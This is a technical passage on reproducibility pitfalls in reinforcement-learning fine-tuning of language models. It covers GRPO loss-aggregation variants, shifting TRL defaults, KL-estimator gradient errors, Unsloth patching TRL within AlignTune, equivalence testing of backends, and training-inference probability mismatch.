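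In alignment training, the wrong answer may be a harmful one. Even if a reward model gave a long harmful answer and a short harmful answer the same low score, the response mean would penalise the long one less.

The token mean also depends on which tokens the software pools. TRL's `bnpo` option pools only the tokens on one device. If both example responses are on one GPU, every token has a weight of 1/110. If they are on separate GPUs, each GPU averages over its own response, which restores the weights of 0.05 and 0.005. The number of devices therefore changes the algorithm even when the total batch stays the same. TRL's `dapo` option avoids this by counting tokens across all devices. Swift's *Loss Types*, the reference page of the ms-swift framework, describes the same difference between its own `bnpo` and `dapo` options.

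### What the evidence for Dr. GRPO and DAPO supports

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen et al., 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops two divisions from GRPO, one by response length and one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one of eight answers is right and 0.5 if four are, so the division scales up the harder prompt's weight about 1.5 times as much as the easier one's.

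A learned reward model can make this worse. Two responses with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two with scores of 0 and 1, although a gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model. Most published tests of GRPO variants use mathematics problems in which a program checks the answer, so they provide little evidence about this case.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* credits Dr. GRPO with "superior accuracy on AIME 2024", a mathematics competition with 30 problems. This refers to a score of 43.3 per cent, or 13 problems, for a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The models it was ranked against came from other groups, which used their own data and settings, and one of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, started from the general Qwen2.5-7B instead of the mathematics version. Because the ranking compares whole training recipes, it does not show that a different loss aggregation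 raises accuracy.

The same paper also reports a controlled experiment that trains one 1.5-billion-parameter base model on the same questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Rewards were similar, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Given the derivation above, removing length normalisation is the likely cause, but Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so confirming this would require a run that removes only one.

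*DAPO* (Qiying Yu et al., 2025) started from GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and added five changes one at a time, so its results are easier to attribute to individual changes. The table shows the AIME 2024 score after each addition, alongside TRL's default.

| Change, in the order added | Score after the change | TRL's default |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 | |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | off |
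| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 | 1.2 |
| Penalise responses close to the length limit | 41 | off |
| Token mean | 42 | on |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | not supported |

Dynamic sampling skips prompts on which all the answers are right or all are wrong, because those answers have zero advantage, and draws other prompts until the batch is full. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* marks it as unsupported. A researcher who sets `loss_type` to `dapo`, or leaves it at that default, gets the component that added one of the twenty points. Each gain depends on the changes made before it, so a different order might have split the twenty points differently. Still, a researcher who uses only this setting and reports the result as "DAPO" has tested very little of the method.

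The components also interact. Under the token mean, a group whose answers are all correct contributes nothing to the gradient, but its tokens still enlarge the divisor. If such groups supply half the tokens in a batch, every other token gets half the weight it would have without them. Dynamic sampling removes both this effect and the wasted generation.

Raising the clipping limit has no effect by itself under TRL's defaults. TRL makes one update per batch of responses, so when it computes the loss, the policy being trained is identical to the one that generated the responses. The ratio of their probabilities is 1, so a limit above 1 is never reached. A researcher who compared limits of 1.2 and 1.28 with one update per batch would see only noise and might conclude that GRPO is insensitive to clipping.

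The name Dr. GRPO also covers different settings in TRL and verl. In TRL, setting `loss_type` to `dr_grpo` changes the aggregation but leaves on the division by the standard deviation, which a separate field, `scale_rewards`, controls. In verl, according to its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a user has to change the aggregation mode and turn off both the KL loss and the division by the standard deviation.

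### How TRL's defaults moved

The defaults listed on TRL's own reference page have changed over time, and the table shows four editions of the page. Two describe the development version that followed a stable release, so some of their values may not have reached users until the next release.

| Default | 0.14.0, January 2025 | After 0.16.1, spring 2025 | 0.22.1, late August 2025 | After 1.6.0, 2026 |
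|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss aggregation | response mean | token mean per device | token mean, all devices | token mean, all devices |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sampling limited to the top 50 tokens | no setting | yes | no | no |
| Correction for text generated by vLLM | none | none | none | on |
| Where vLLM runs, if used | separate device | separate server | separate server | same process as training |

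The 0.14.0 edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* follows the original GRPO formula. Pan dates TRL's switch to token-level aggregation to August 2025, but the spring 2025 edition of *GRPO Trainer* already lists the per-device token mean as the default, so the August change apparently replaced a local average with a global one. With one response per device, the local average equals the response mean, so users with that setup went from the response mean to the token mean.

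The KL coefficient dropped from 0.04 to 0 between the spring edition and version 0.22.1. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* for 0.22.1 says that several recent studies found the KL penalty unnecessary, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. It omits the spring edition's warning that long runs without the penalty "may be numerically unstable".

All three studies trained on reasoning problems with checkable answers, so they had no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. Alignment training often uses one and often starts from a model that already refuses some requests, so the new default may suit mathematics but be a poor choice for a safety comparison. Either way, a GRPO baseline from early 2025 and one from 2026 differ in whether anything keeps the policy near its starting point.

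Sampling changed as well. If the model gives one token a probability of 90 per cent and a single alternative the other 10, a temperature of 0.9 raises the first to about 92 per cent. A top-50 limit removes every token outside the 50 most likely. Both settings make the responses in a group more alike, so in more groups every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

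TRL 0.23.0, released in September 2025, added a correction for runs in which vLLM, a fast text-generation library, produces the responses. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the correction as on by default. It reweights tokens when vLLM and the training software assign them different probabilities, and caps the weight at 2. A researcher who upgraded from 0.22.1 and turned on vLLM for speed therefore also changed the loss.

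The edition after 1.6.0 is inconsistent about the current form of this correction. Its text describes truncation as the default, as does Pan's record, but its parameter list gives the default as `sequence_mask`, with a limit of 3. A methods section based on the text could therefore name the wrong correction. Truncation would reduce a weight of 5 to 3, whereas masking sets it to 0 and so discards the response. At the sequence level, the software applies the limit to a whole response, where small differences between many tokens accumulate, so a long response is more likely to exceed it.

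A fix in a later release can change a run even if no default changes. Version 0.24.0 made vLLM return probabilities that take the sampling temperature into account. In 0.23, a run at a temperature of 0.9 presumably computed its correction from two sets of probabilities that were scaled differently. The fix makes no difference at the default temperature of 1.

TRL 1.0, announced in March 2026, changed little for a major release. Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* lists one changed default for GRPO: vLLM now runs in the same process as training instead of on a separate server. This mainly affects speed and memory, but it can also change the batch size. A user with eight GPUs who had kept one for the server trained on seven. With TRL's default of eight responses per device, training on all eight GPUs raises the batch from 56 responses to 64.

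The guide describes the last step of the upgrade accurately, but readers could easily mistake it for a full history. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* explains that the developers deliberately spread the breaking changes over the earlier 0.x releases. Someone who upgrades from 0.16 to 1.0 and reads only the guide would expect one new default but get at least five. The guide does refer readers with older versions to the release notes.

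These changes can affect even an example meant for replication. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a configuration for the reasoning stages of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. It sets $\beta$ to 0.001, the learning rate to $4\times10^{-5}$ and the group size to 16, and it turns on vLLM, but it doesn't set the aggregation rule or the correction. The same configuration would therefore train without a correction under TRL 0.22.1 and with one under 0.23.0.

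Training curves are a poor way to notice these differences. According to one reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the advantages cancel when there is a single update per batch, so the logged loss is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. This is exact for the response mean, where setting $\beta = 0$ would keep the logged loss at zero while the gradients still train the model. Under the token mean, the advantages cancel only if right and wrong answers are equally long. In the example of 10 and 100 tokens, the logged loss is $(100-10)/110 = 0.82$. A higher loss in one version than in another may therefore only mean that wrong answers are longer than right ones.

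### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

A researcher who turns the KL penalty back on still has to know how the framework computes it. *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports that several open-source projects used KL estimates that were right on average but had the wrong gradient.

For a token that the policy has just generated, let $d = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Frameworks commonly offer three estimators:

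$$k_1 = d, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-d} + d - 1.$$

Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both equal the KL divergence, and $k_3$ has the advantage of never being negative. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. The correct gradient weights each token's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by $d$, and differentiating two of the three estimators gives different weights.

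| Estimator in the loss | Weight on the token's gradient | Weight at $d = 3$ | Weight at $d = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $k_2$ | $d$ | 3 | −3 |
| $k_3$ | $1 - e^{-d}$ | 0.95 | −19.1 |

With $k_1$, every token has the same weight, and because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. $k_2$ gives the correct gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. With $k_3$, the expected gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta]$.

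The last error is small near the reference model, because $1-e^{-d}$ is close to $d$ when $d$ is small, but it grows as the policy moves away. A policy that exploits a reward model tends to write text that the reference model would very rarely produce, which makes $d$ large and positive. The weight from $k_3$ then levels off at 1, while the correct weight, $d$, keeps increasing. TRL's documentation gives the formula for $k_3$ that DeepSeekMath used.

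The estimator's effect also depends on where it is placed. If the software subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward, as RLHF with PPO usually does, it does not differentiate the estimate, and the policy gradient itself supplies the weight $d$. "KL penalty with the $k_1$ estimator" can therefore mean a working penalty or one that does nothing on average.

Tang and Munos identify a further error that affects even $k_2$ when the software computes it token by token. An early token influences which tokens follow, and therefore how far the rest of the response diverges from the reference. A loss that treats each token separately omits this influence and gives only part of the gradient.

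One fix, from DeepSeek-V3.2, multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before differentiating. When the two policies are equal, the product rule gives a weight of $k_3 + (1 - e^{-d})$, which simplifies to $d$. TRL added this as an option in version 0.26.0. Its documentation after version 1.6.0 lists the option as off by default, but Pan's October 2026 record has TRL applying it whenever $\beta$ is above zero. This default, too, seems to have changed during 2026, so the same $\beta$ of 0.04 would restrain a policy differently before and after the change.

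NVIDIA's NeMo RL took longer to adopt a correction. As Pan recounts, a developer added Tang and Munos's gradient as an option in June 2025 but withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a fix to the KL computation applied that gradient to every run with a KL penalty. The fix added no new setting, so a run from before it and a run from after it can have identical resolved configurations but different gradients.

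The failed experiment is some evidence that the error is often harmless, and a small $\beta$ limits its effect. The error is most likely to distort comparisons where the penalty is strong, the policy moves far from the reference, or the claim is about the penalty itself.

### The same name in other frameworks

The verl documentation for version 0.4.0 lists a default KL coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of TRL's old value. But the setting that adds the penalty to the loss is off by default, and the documentation tells users to turn it on for GRPO. A user who forgets will still see 0.001 in the resolved configuration and may report a penalty that was never in the loss. verl also lets users choose the KL estimator, and the option `kl` selects $k_1$, which has no effect on average when it is part of the loss. Like TRL, verl averages the loss over all tokens by default, although its documentation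 says the original GRPO averages within each response first.

In 2025, OpenRLHF's training script defaulted to a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 and the $k_1$ estimator. It put the penalty in the reward, where $k_1$ works as intended, unless the user passed a flag to move it into the loss. A user who passed that flag and kept $k_1$ would have lost the penalty's restraining effect without getting an error message.

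A researcher who selected GRPO in each framework and left the other defaults unchanged could therefore get no KL penalty in TRL, a coefficient of 0.001 that the loss does not use in verl, and an active penalty of 0.01 in OpenRLHF. These defaults come from different dates, and any of them may have changed since. The differences are still large enough that comparing a GRPO baseline from one framework with a new method in another is unfair until someone has matched the settings by hand.

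Frameworks also use different names for the same setting. The upper clipping limit is `epsilon_high` in TRL and `clip_ratio_high` in verl, while OpenRLHF sets both the lower and upper limits in one field, `eps_clip_low_high`. Frameworks also differ in whether they correct for the generation software automatically. TRL turns its correction on when vLLM is enabled. NeMo RL users have to turn it on themselves when generation and training run at the same time, and NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* describes it as required for convergence in that case.

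Libraries also differ in how they handle failures of the reward function. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) notes that the Verifiers library gives a response a reward of zero if the reward function crashes, whereas TRL marks a missing reward as NaN (not a number). A reward of zero treats the response as a wrong answer, which lowers the group's mean reward and raises the advantage of every other response in the group.

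### Comparing configurations before scores

The first step in a comparison is to run both methods on the same release, preferably the same commit. A range such as "TRL 0.22 or later" covers runs with and without the vLLM correction.

The next step, before looking at any score, is to print the two resolved configurations, including the generation settings, and decide whether each difference between them is part of the method. If the comparison is between Dr. GRPO and GRPO, the aggregation rule and reward scaling should differ, because those changes define Dr. GRPO, but the temperature should be the same. Whether the KL coefficient should differ is less clear. The Dr. GRPO paper also removes the KL penalty, but it does so because its rewards come from a checker. With a learned reward model, the comparison should either give both methods the same penalty or test each with and without it.

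The written description should then name the variant in enough detail that a reader could pick the right options in another framework. For a run with TRL's recent defaults, it might read, "GRPO with the token mean over all devices, advantages divided by the group's standard deviation, no KL penalty, one update per batch, temperature 1.0, and vLLM generation with sequence-level masking at 3." This rules out most of the confusions above, while "GRPO (TRL defaults)" does so only if the version is also given.

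A small numerical test is more reliable than documentation for finding differences that no setting records. A researcher can pass the loss function two made-up responses of 10 and 100 tokens, with advantages +1 and −1 and no KL penalty, then read the gradient with respect to each token's log-probability. If the short response's gradients are ten times as large, the software uses the response mean. If the gradients are equal in size, lengthening one response distinguishes the token mean, under which they shrink, from the constant divisor, under which they stay the same. Splitting the pair across two devices shows whether averaging is local. To test the KL penalty, the researcher can set the advantages to zero, turn the penalty on and compare the KL gradients at log-ratios of 3 and 1. The first should be three times the second, but plain $k_3$ gives a factor of only 1.5.

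The test takes minutes and needs no trained model. Comparing against published baselines takes more work. If a paper from early 2025 reports a GRPO safety score and a new method runs on a 2026 release, restoring the old defaults by hand removes the known differences but not the effects of bug fixes made between the two releases. It is safer to rerun the baseline on the new release, once with the old defaults and once with the new ones. If the two baselines differ by as much as the new method's lead, the lead may come more from the release than from the method.

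## Choosing a backend and keeping others out of the run

Two runs with the same TRL release and resolved configuration can still execute different code, because another library may have replaced parts of TRL or Transformers in memory. Unsloth, the faster of AlignTune's two backends, builds on both libraries and replaces some of their classes and functions with its own versions.

### How one import changes another library

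Python loads a library the first time a program imports it. The whole program shares that copy until the process ends, and any part of the program can alter it. An error trace on Good First Issue, a website that collects open GitHub issues, shows that one version of Unsloth assigned its own trainer class to the name TRL uses for its trainer. Any code that looked up the trainer in TRL after that got Unsloth's.

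Unsloth replaces far more than one class. Importing its model loader is enough to make Unsloth go through every trainer module in TRL (danielhanchen, 2026, *Silence non-actionable TRL trainer import failures*). Code in a later proposal, *Extend TRL experimental patching and vLLM readiness* (danielhanchen), also replaces each trainer's configuration class. If Unsloth's class has a different default seed or optimiser, a script that sets neither will train differently after someone adds the import.

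The replacement code may not be in an installed package. In another trace on Good First Issue, a script that calls `DPOTrainer` runs `UnslothDPOTrainer.py` from a cache folder in the script's working directory. Pinning TRL's version does not identify that file, so researchers who use Unsloth should save the folder with the run.

The order of imports matters because a script keeps whichever class it fetched first:

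```python
from trl import DPOTrainer   # the script now holds TRL's own class
import unsloth               # changes TRL's copy, too late for this script
```

If the two lines are reversed, the script gets Unsloth's class. oKatanaaa lost a day to crashes and memory errors before finding that the import order caused them, and in February 2025 contributed a fix to Unsloth that warns when a program imports TRL first. However, the example in Hugging Face's *Unsloth Integration* imports TRL before Unsloth.

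Importing TRL before Unsloth does not guarantee an unmodified run either. Unsloth can also change a function inside an existing class, which affects scripts that have already imported that class. A run can therefore use TRL's trainer with Unsloth's model code.

The warning, as quoted on Good First Issue, covers only slower code and memory problems, not different results. Lyngkhoi and colleagues write that import order can also change training dynamics under identical configurations, which would be harder to notice than a crash or memory error. This is plausible given the mechanism, but they report no experiment that varies the order. In Good First Issue's *[Bug] After adding import unsloth to the first line of the script* (2025), a user reports that GRPO training failed with the added import and worked again without it. The script was partly AI-generated and used an unusual optimiser, so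 the report does little to identify the cause.

### AlignTune's backend factory

AlignTune handles the choice of backend in one place, called a backend factory, which has one function for supervised fine-tuning and another for reinforcement learning and DPO. A researcher passes in the model, data, hyperparameters and backend name, and the function returns a trainer. Replacing `backend="trl"` with `backend="unsloth"` switches backends without changing the rest of the call. This prevents errors from translating settings by hand, but settings omitted from the call may still differ because each backend fills in its own defaults.

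When a researcher selects TRL, the factory sets three environment variables, `PURE_TRL_MODE`, `TRL_ONLY_MODE` and `DISABLE_UNSLOTH_FOR_TRL`, which are meant to block Unsloth's changes. When the researcher selects Unsloth, the factory clears them and only then imports the library. A helper first checks whether the PyTorch and CUDA versions are suitable. The factory accepts the backend's name as plain text because importing AlignTune's list of backends could load Unsloth by accident.

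An environment variable blocks nothing unless some code reads it. AlignTune's code appears to read these three, since their names don't begin with `UNSLOTH` as Unsloth's own switches do. If so, the flags stop AlignTune from loading Unsloth, but they don't stop a notebook from importing it directly. They also can't undo changes Unsloth has already made, so a researcher who trains with Unsloth and then selects TRL in the same process probably gets a modified TRL run.

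Loading TRL first can cause a different problem. Unsloth should load before TRL, but AlignTune doesn't import Unsloth until someone requests it. If the process has already loaded TRL by then, the late import could cause the problem oKatanaaa spent a day on, unless AlignTune fetches TRL's classes again afterwards.

Two lines, placed just before training starts, catch the most obvious contamination:

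```python
print("unsloth" in sys.modules)   # should be False in a TRL run
print(DPOTrainer.__module__)      # should begin with "trl."
```

The log of a TRL run should never contain a message that begins "Unsloth: Will patch your computer". A version of Unsloth's code hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory prints this message on import.

### When the requested backend is unavailable

If Unsloth is missing, incompatible with the GPU driver or unable to run the chosen algorithm, AlignTune's documentation is unclear about whether the software stops with an error or continues with another backend. Lyngkhoi and colleagues list "automatic fallback" as a feature, but describe it as an error message that points the user to TRL. Lexsi Labs promises both automatic fallback and "intelligent auto-selection" on its package page. The simplest way to find out is to request Unsloth on a machine without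 it.

The difference matters because a fallback can affect only one of the methods being compared. AlignTune offers GBMPO, a relative of GRPO, only under TRL. If a comparison of GRPO with GBMPO requests Unsloth for both, automatic fallback would run GRPO on Unsloth and GBMPO on TRL. Both configuration files would still list Unsloth, and every repetition would have the same confounder.

The small library Backpropagate documents its fallbacks unusually well. According to Backpropagate's *Training*, if Unsloth's loader fails, the library switches to plain Transformers by default. If the GPU runs out of memory, it halves the batch size and tries again. On a 24-gigabyte card, the default is 4 examples per batch and 4 batches per update, so each update uses 16 examples. After one halving, an update uses 8, assuming the number of batches stays the same. Over 100 steps, a method that needs more memory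 could train on half as many examples as its competitor. On Windows, Backpropagate also computes the loss on the whole conversation instead of only the assistant's responses.

A log line at startup shows whether the two fallbacks are enabled, but a later memory error may still change the batch size. Backpropagate recommends leaving both on in production, where finishing the model may matter more than how it was trained. In a comparison, researchers should turn them off so that an error stops the run, and they can then change the backend for both methods. ModelForge's *Unsloth Provider* describes how users can make such a switch by editing the provider's name in the configuration.

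The published record should include the name and version of the backend that ran. The AlignTune-generated model card for *aligntune-testrun-SFT* (ram-lexsi, 2026) lists the base model, algorithm and backend, but no package versions. It also doesn't show whether "trl" was the backend requested or the one used.

### Processes, environments and containers

Stronger separation than AlignTune's flags is available without any special toolkit.

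| Separation | What it prevents | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in one process | Imports by code that checks the flags | Changes already in memory, direct imports |
| A new process per run | Changes left over from an earlier run | Accidental imports, inherited variables, cached files |
| An environment without Unsloth | Any import of Unsloth from that environment | Versions of TRL, Transformers and PyTorch |
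| A container per backend | Differences in system libraries too | GPU model and driver, unpinned packages |

Each run should at least start in a new process, which adds almost no overhead. Giving the TRL baseline a separate environment without Unsloth protects it better, because its code then cannot import Unsloth. But installing Unsloth in its own environment may bring in a different version of Transformers, which replaces one confounder with another. The lock files of the two environments should therefore list the same version of every package they share.

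Library versions inside containers also need to be pinned. NVIDIA's *Reduced memory use and minimal boilerplate for open models* gives a recipe for running Unsloth that pins the container image, TRL 0.26.1 and the datasets library. It leaves Transformers and Unsloth itself unpinned, so two laboratories that follow it a month apart may run different code. Unsloth's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* advises users with problems to update to the latest version. That is sensible for fixing a broken run, but updating halfway through a comparison means rerunning both methods.

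### AlignTune's two backend experiments

Speed is the usual reason to choose a backend. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured verl at 2.0 to 2.5 times TRL's throughput, but they did not compare the quality of the models trained with each. Lyngkhoi and colleagues compared quality in two experiments that trained the same model under TRL and Unsloth.

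| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | phi-2 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Precision | 4-bit weights | bfloat16 |
| Training data | first half of a preference dataset | 1,000 GSM8K questions |
| Length | 500 steps | at most 200 steps |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Seed | "Default" | 42 |
| Outcome measures | reward margin, preference accuracy, win rate | accuracy |

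GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems. In the GRPO experiment, Unsloth trained 1.28 times as fast as TRL and reached "comparable" accuracy. In the DPO experiment, both trained models improved on the original phi-2, and Unsloth again took less time. Lyngkhoi and colleagues conclude that researchers can choose a backend for efficiency "without introducing confounding variance".

The experiments make a gross failure unlikely, since a badly broken backend would probably not have matched the other. They do not support the stronger conclusion, because the paper reports no repeated seeds, and therefore no estimate of variance. It also does not specify how large a difference can be and still count as comparable.

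Scoring noise alone could hide a difference worth knowing about. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If both models answer about 75 per cent correctly, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between them is about 3.3 points either way, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Lyngkhoi and colleagues do not say how many questions they used. Their example evaluation uses 100, which would widen the interval to 12 points either way. Comparing the models question by question could narrow these intervals, but including differences between training runs would widen them.

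The two DPO runs may also have differed in more than the backend. Their optimiser came from "Unsloth/TRL defaults", and the seed entry does not show whether both runs used the same seed. Unsloth's own DPO example sets two seeds, 3407 for the adapter and 42 for the trainer, and uses an optimiser with 8-bit averages. AlignTune's experiments also used an adapter dropout of 0.05, which randomly switches off part of the adapter's input. Hugging Face's Unsloth page says Unsloth is optimised for zero dropout, so the measured speedup may understate what Unsloth can do.

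The isolation test lacks TRL runs with Unsloth imported and isolation off, in each import order. Without them, nobody can tell whether isolation prevented a change in the results or whether the results would have been the same anyway. Lyngkhoi and colleagues report that isolated TRL runs matched those in an environment without Unsloth, but they give no table of results. They then compare the isolated runs with Unsloth runs in which the flags were off.

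Neither experiment measured harmful answers or refusals. A backend difference that leaves arithmetic unchanged could still affect responses to prompts that the model is about equally likely to help with or refuse.

### Scoring one fixed batch under both backends

To check for differences between two backends before starting full runs, a researcher can give both the same weights and examples and compare their calculations before the first weight update.

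Comparing backends from an untrained adapter can mislead in two ways. DPO's loss starts at $\log 2$ for every pair, even if a backend has computed both models' probabilities wrongly in the same way, so the initial loss can't reveal that error. Gradient norms can also differ between two correct backends if their adapter seeds differ, because a standard adapter is a product of two matrices, $BA$, with $A$ random and $B$ zero at the start, and the gradient for $B$ depends on $A$. Training briefly under one backend, saving the adapter and loading it into both avoids these problems.

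The researcher then saves perhaps 32 preference pairs, turns off dropout and starts a new process for each backend. Every backend must load the base weights from the same files. One of AlignTune's Unsloth examples loads weights that Unsloth has already converted to 4 bits, which may not match weights converted elsewhere.

| Quantity | Expected agreement | Likely sources of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
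| Tokens and loss mask | exact | chat template, truncation, padding |
| Log-probability of each token | within rounding | weights, model code, precision |
| Loss | within rounding | $\beta$, loss variant, averaging |
| Gradient norm and direction | within rounding | backward pass, frozen layers |
| Weights after one update | within rounding | optimiser, learning rate, clipping |

The gradient's direction belongs in the table because two gradients of the same length can point in different directions. For GRPO, the saved batch must also contain the responses, their rewards and the log-probabilities from the policy that generated them. Otherwise each backend would generate its own responses, and the comparison would mix differences in generation with differences in training.

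Log-probabilities from different backends can't be expected to match exactly, even though Hugging Face's Unsloth page advertises "0% approximation error". Two programs can implement the same formula without approximation and still round differently, and faster backends often gain part of their speed by adding numbers in a different order. Order matters in bfloat16 because $256 + 1$ rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, whereas adding $1 + 1$ first gives 258.

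To judge whether a difference between backends is only rounding, the researcher can repeat the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic and measure how far each backend's results differ from the 32-bit results. If both differ by an average of 0.004 per token, rounding is a good explanation. If one differs by 0.004 and the other by 0.05, the second may have a bug and is worth checking.

The sign of the differences matters as well as their size, because errors with the same sign add up over a response, while random errors of the same size mostly cancel. Suppose one backend makes every token's log-probability too high by 0.001. The total error is 0.5 for a preferred response of 500 tokens and 0.1 for a rejected one of 100. The gap between the two responses' log-probabilities shifts by 0.4, or 0.04 after multiplication by $\beta = 0.1$. Most of this error cancels if the same backend also scores the reference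 model, but it remains if the reference log-probabilities come from the other backend.

### Full runs against a margin set in advance

Passing the fixed-batch test rules out many faults, but small rounding differences can grow over hundreds of updates, and data order or the learning-rate schedule may differ later in the run. Showing that two backends are interchangeable therefore requires full runs with several seeds.

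An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for this claim. With few seeds it will often find no significant difference simply because it has too little data. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before training, the researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest backend effect that would not matter, and afterwards checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If $d$ is the difference between the two backends' mean scores, $s$ the standard deviation between seeds and $n$ the number of seeds per backend, the backends pass when

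$$|d| + t\,s\,\sqrt{2/n} < \delta,$$

where $t$ is the 95th percentile of Student's $t$ distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom. This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

The equivalence margin should depend on the comparison the backends will be used for. If a researcher hopes to detect a 4-point difference in harmful answers between methods A and B, a backend effect of 1 point might be tolerable, but an effect of 4 points would not be. The test should also use the harmful-answer rate, because equivalence in mathematics accuracy does not imply equivalence in harmful answers.

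Suppose that $\delta$ is 1 point and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With five seeds per backend, the second term in the formula is 1.18, so the backends cannot pass even if their means are identical. With ten seeds, the term falls to 0.78, and two truly equivalent backends would pass about 40 per cent of the time. With twenty, this rises to about 86 per cent. AlignTune reports one run per backend, so $s$ cannot be estimated from its results.

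Forty full runs take a lot of compute, and most comparisons of training methods don't need them if both methods run on the same backend. Any effect that the backend has on both methods equally then cancels. Unsloth may still help A more than B. A researcher can test for this by training both methods under both backends and checking whether A's lead changes. With the same number of seeds in each of the four groups, the standard error of that change is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a difference between two groups, so reaching the same precision takes twice as many seeds per group.

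## When generation and training software disagree about probabilities

Using one backend for both methods removes the differences between training libraries. But a reinforcement learning run usually still contains two implementations of the model, one to generate responses and one to compute gradients. Even with the same weights, they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. This training-inference mismatch can make a run collapse, and some methods are more robust to it than others.

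### Why one run uses two programs

Reinforcement learning needs responses from the current model at every step, and generating them takes most of the time. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that put generation at about 80 per cent of each step. Developers therefore generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which produces text token by token for many prompts at once. A training engine, such as PyTorch's FSDP or NVIDIA's Megatron, then processes each finished response in a single pass and computes the gradients. After the update, the framework copies the new weights to the inference engine.

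Both engines implement the same formulas, but they add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. In bfloat16, for example, $256 + 1 + 1$ gives either 256 or 258, depending on which addition is done first. Each layer of a language model adds up thousands of products. A GPU may split such a sum into pieces and combine them afterwards, and the split often depends on how many requests it is processing at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason why inference servers give varying answers to the same prompt. Horace He points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, so the variation does not come from parallel cores finishing in random order, which many engineers had blamed.

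Horace He sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The number of GPUs also affects the output. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the GPUs add their partial results, so four GPUs group the additions differently from two. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with three batch sizes on one, two, four and eight GPUs. With the random seed fixed, the twelve set-ups gave twelve different answers to every AIME 2024 problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating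 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the GPU version can also change answers.

Precision determines how large these differences become. BF16 (bfloat16) and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16, so BF16 rounds eight times as coarsely. But BF16 can hold values up to about $10^{38}$, whereas FP16 overflows above roughly 65,000. Most developers train in BF16 because it rarely overflows.

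Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks (experts), are especially sensitive because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts process a token, and this changes the rest of the computation.

### The mismatch as a difference of log-probabilities

For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, the mismatch is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

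where both engines hold the same weights. If the training engine gives the token a probability of 0.50 and the inference engine 0.51, $\delta_t$ is about −0.02.

Most tokens show almost no mismatch, but a few show a large one. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) recorded log-probability differences near 1 in ordinary training batches, meaning that one engine assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In one response, vLLM generated "The problem states that", but the training engine assigned a 56 per cent probability to a colon and a line break after "states".

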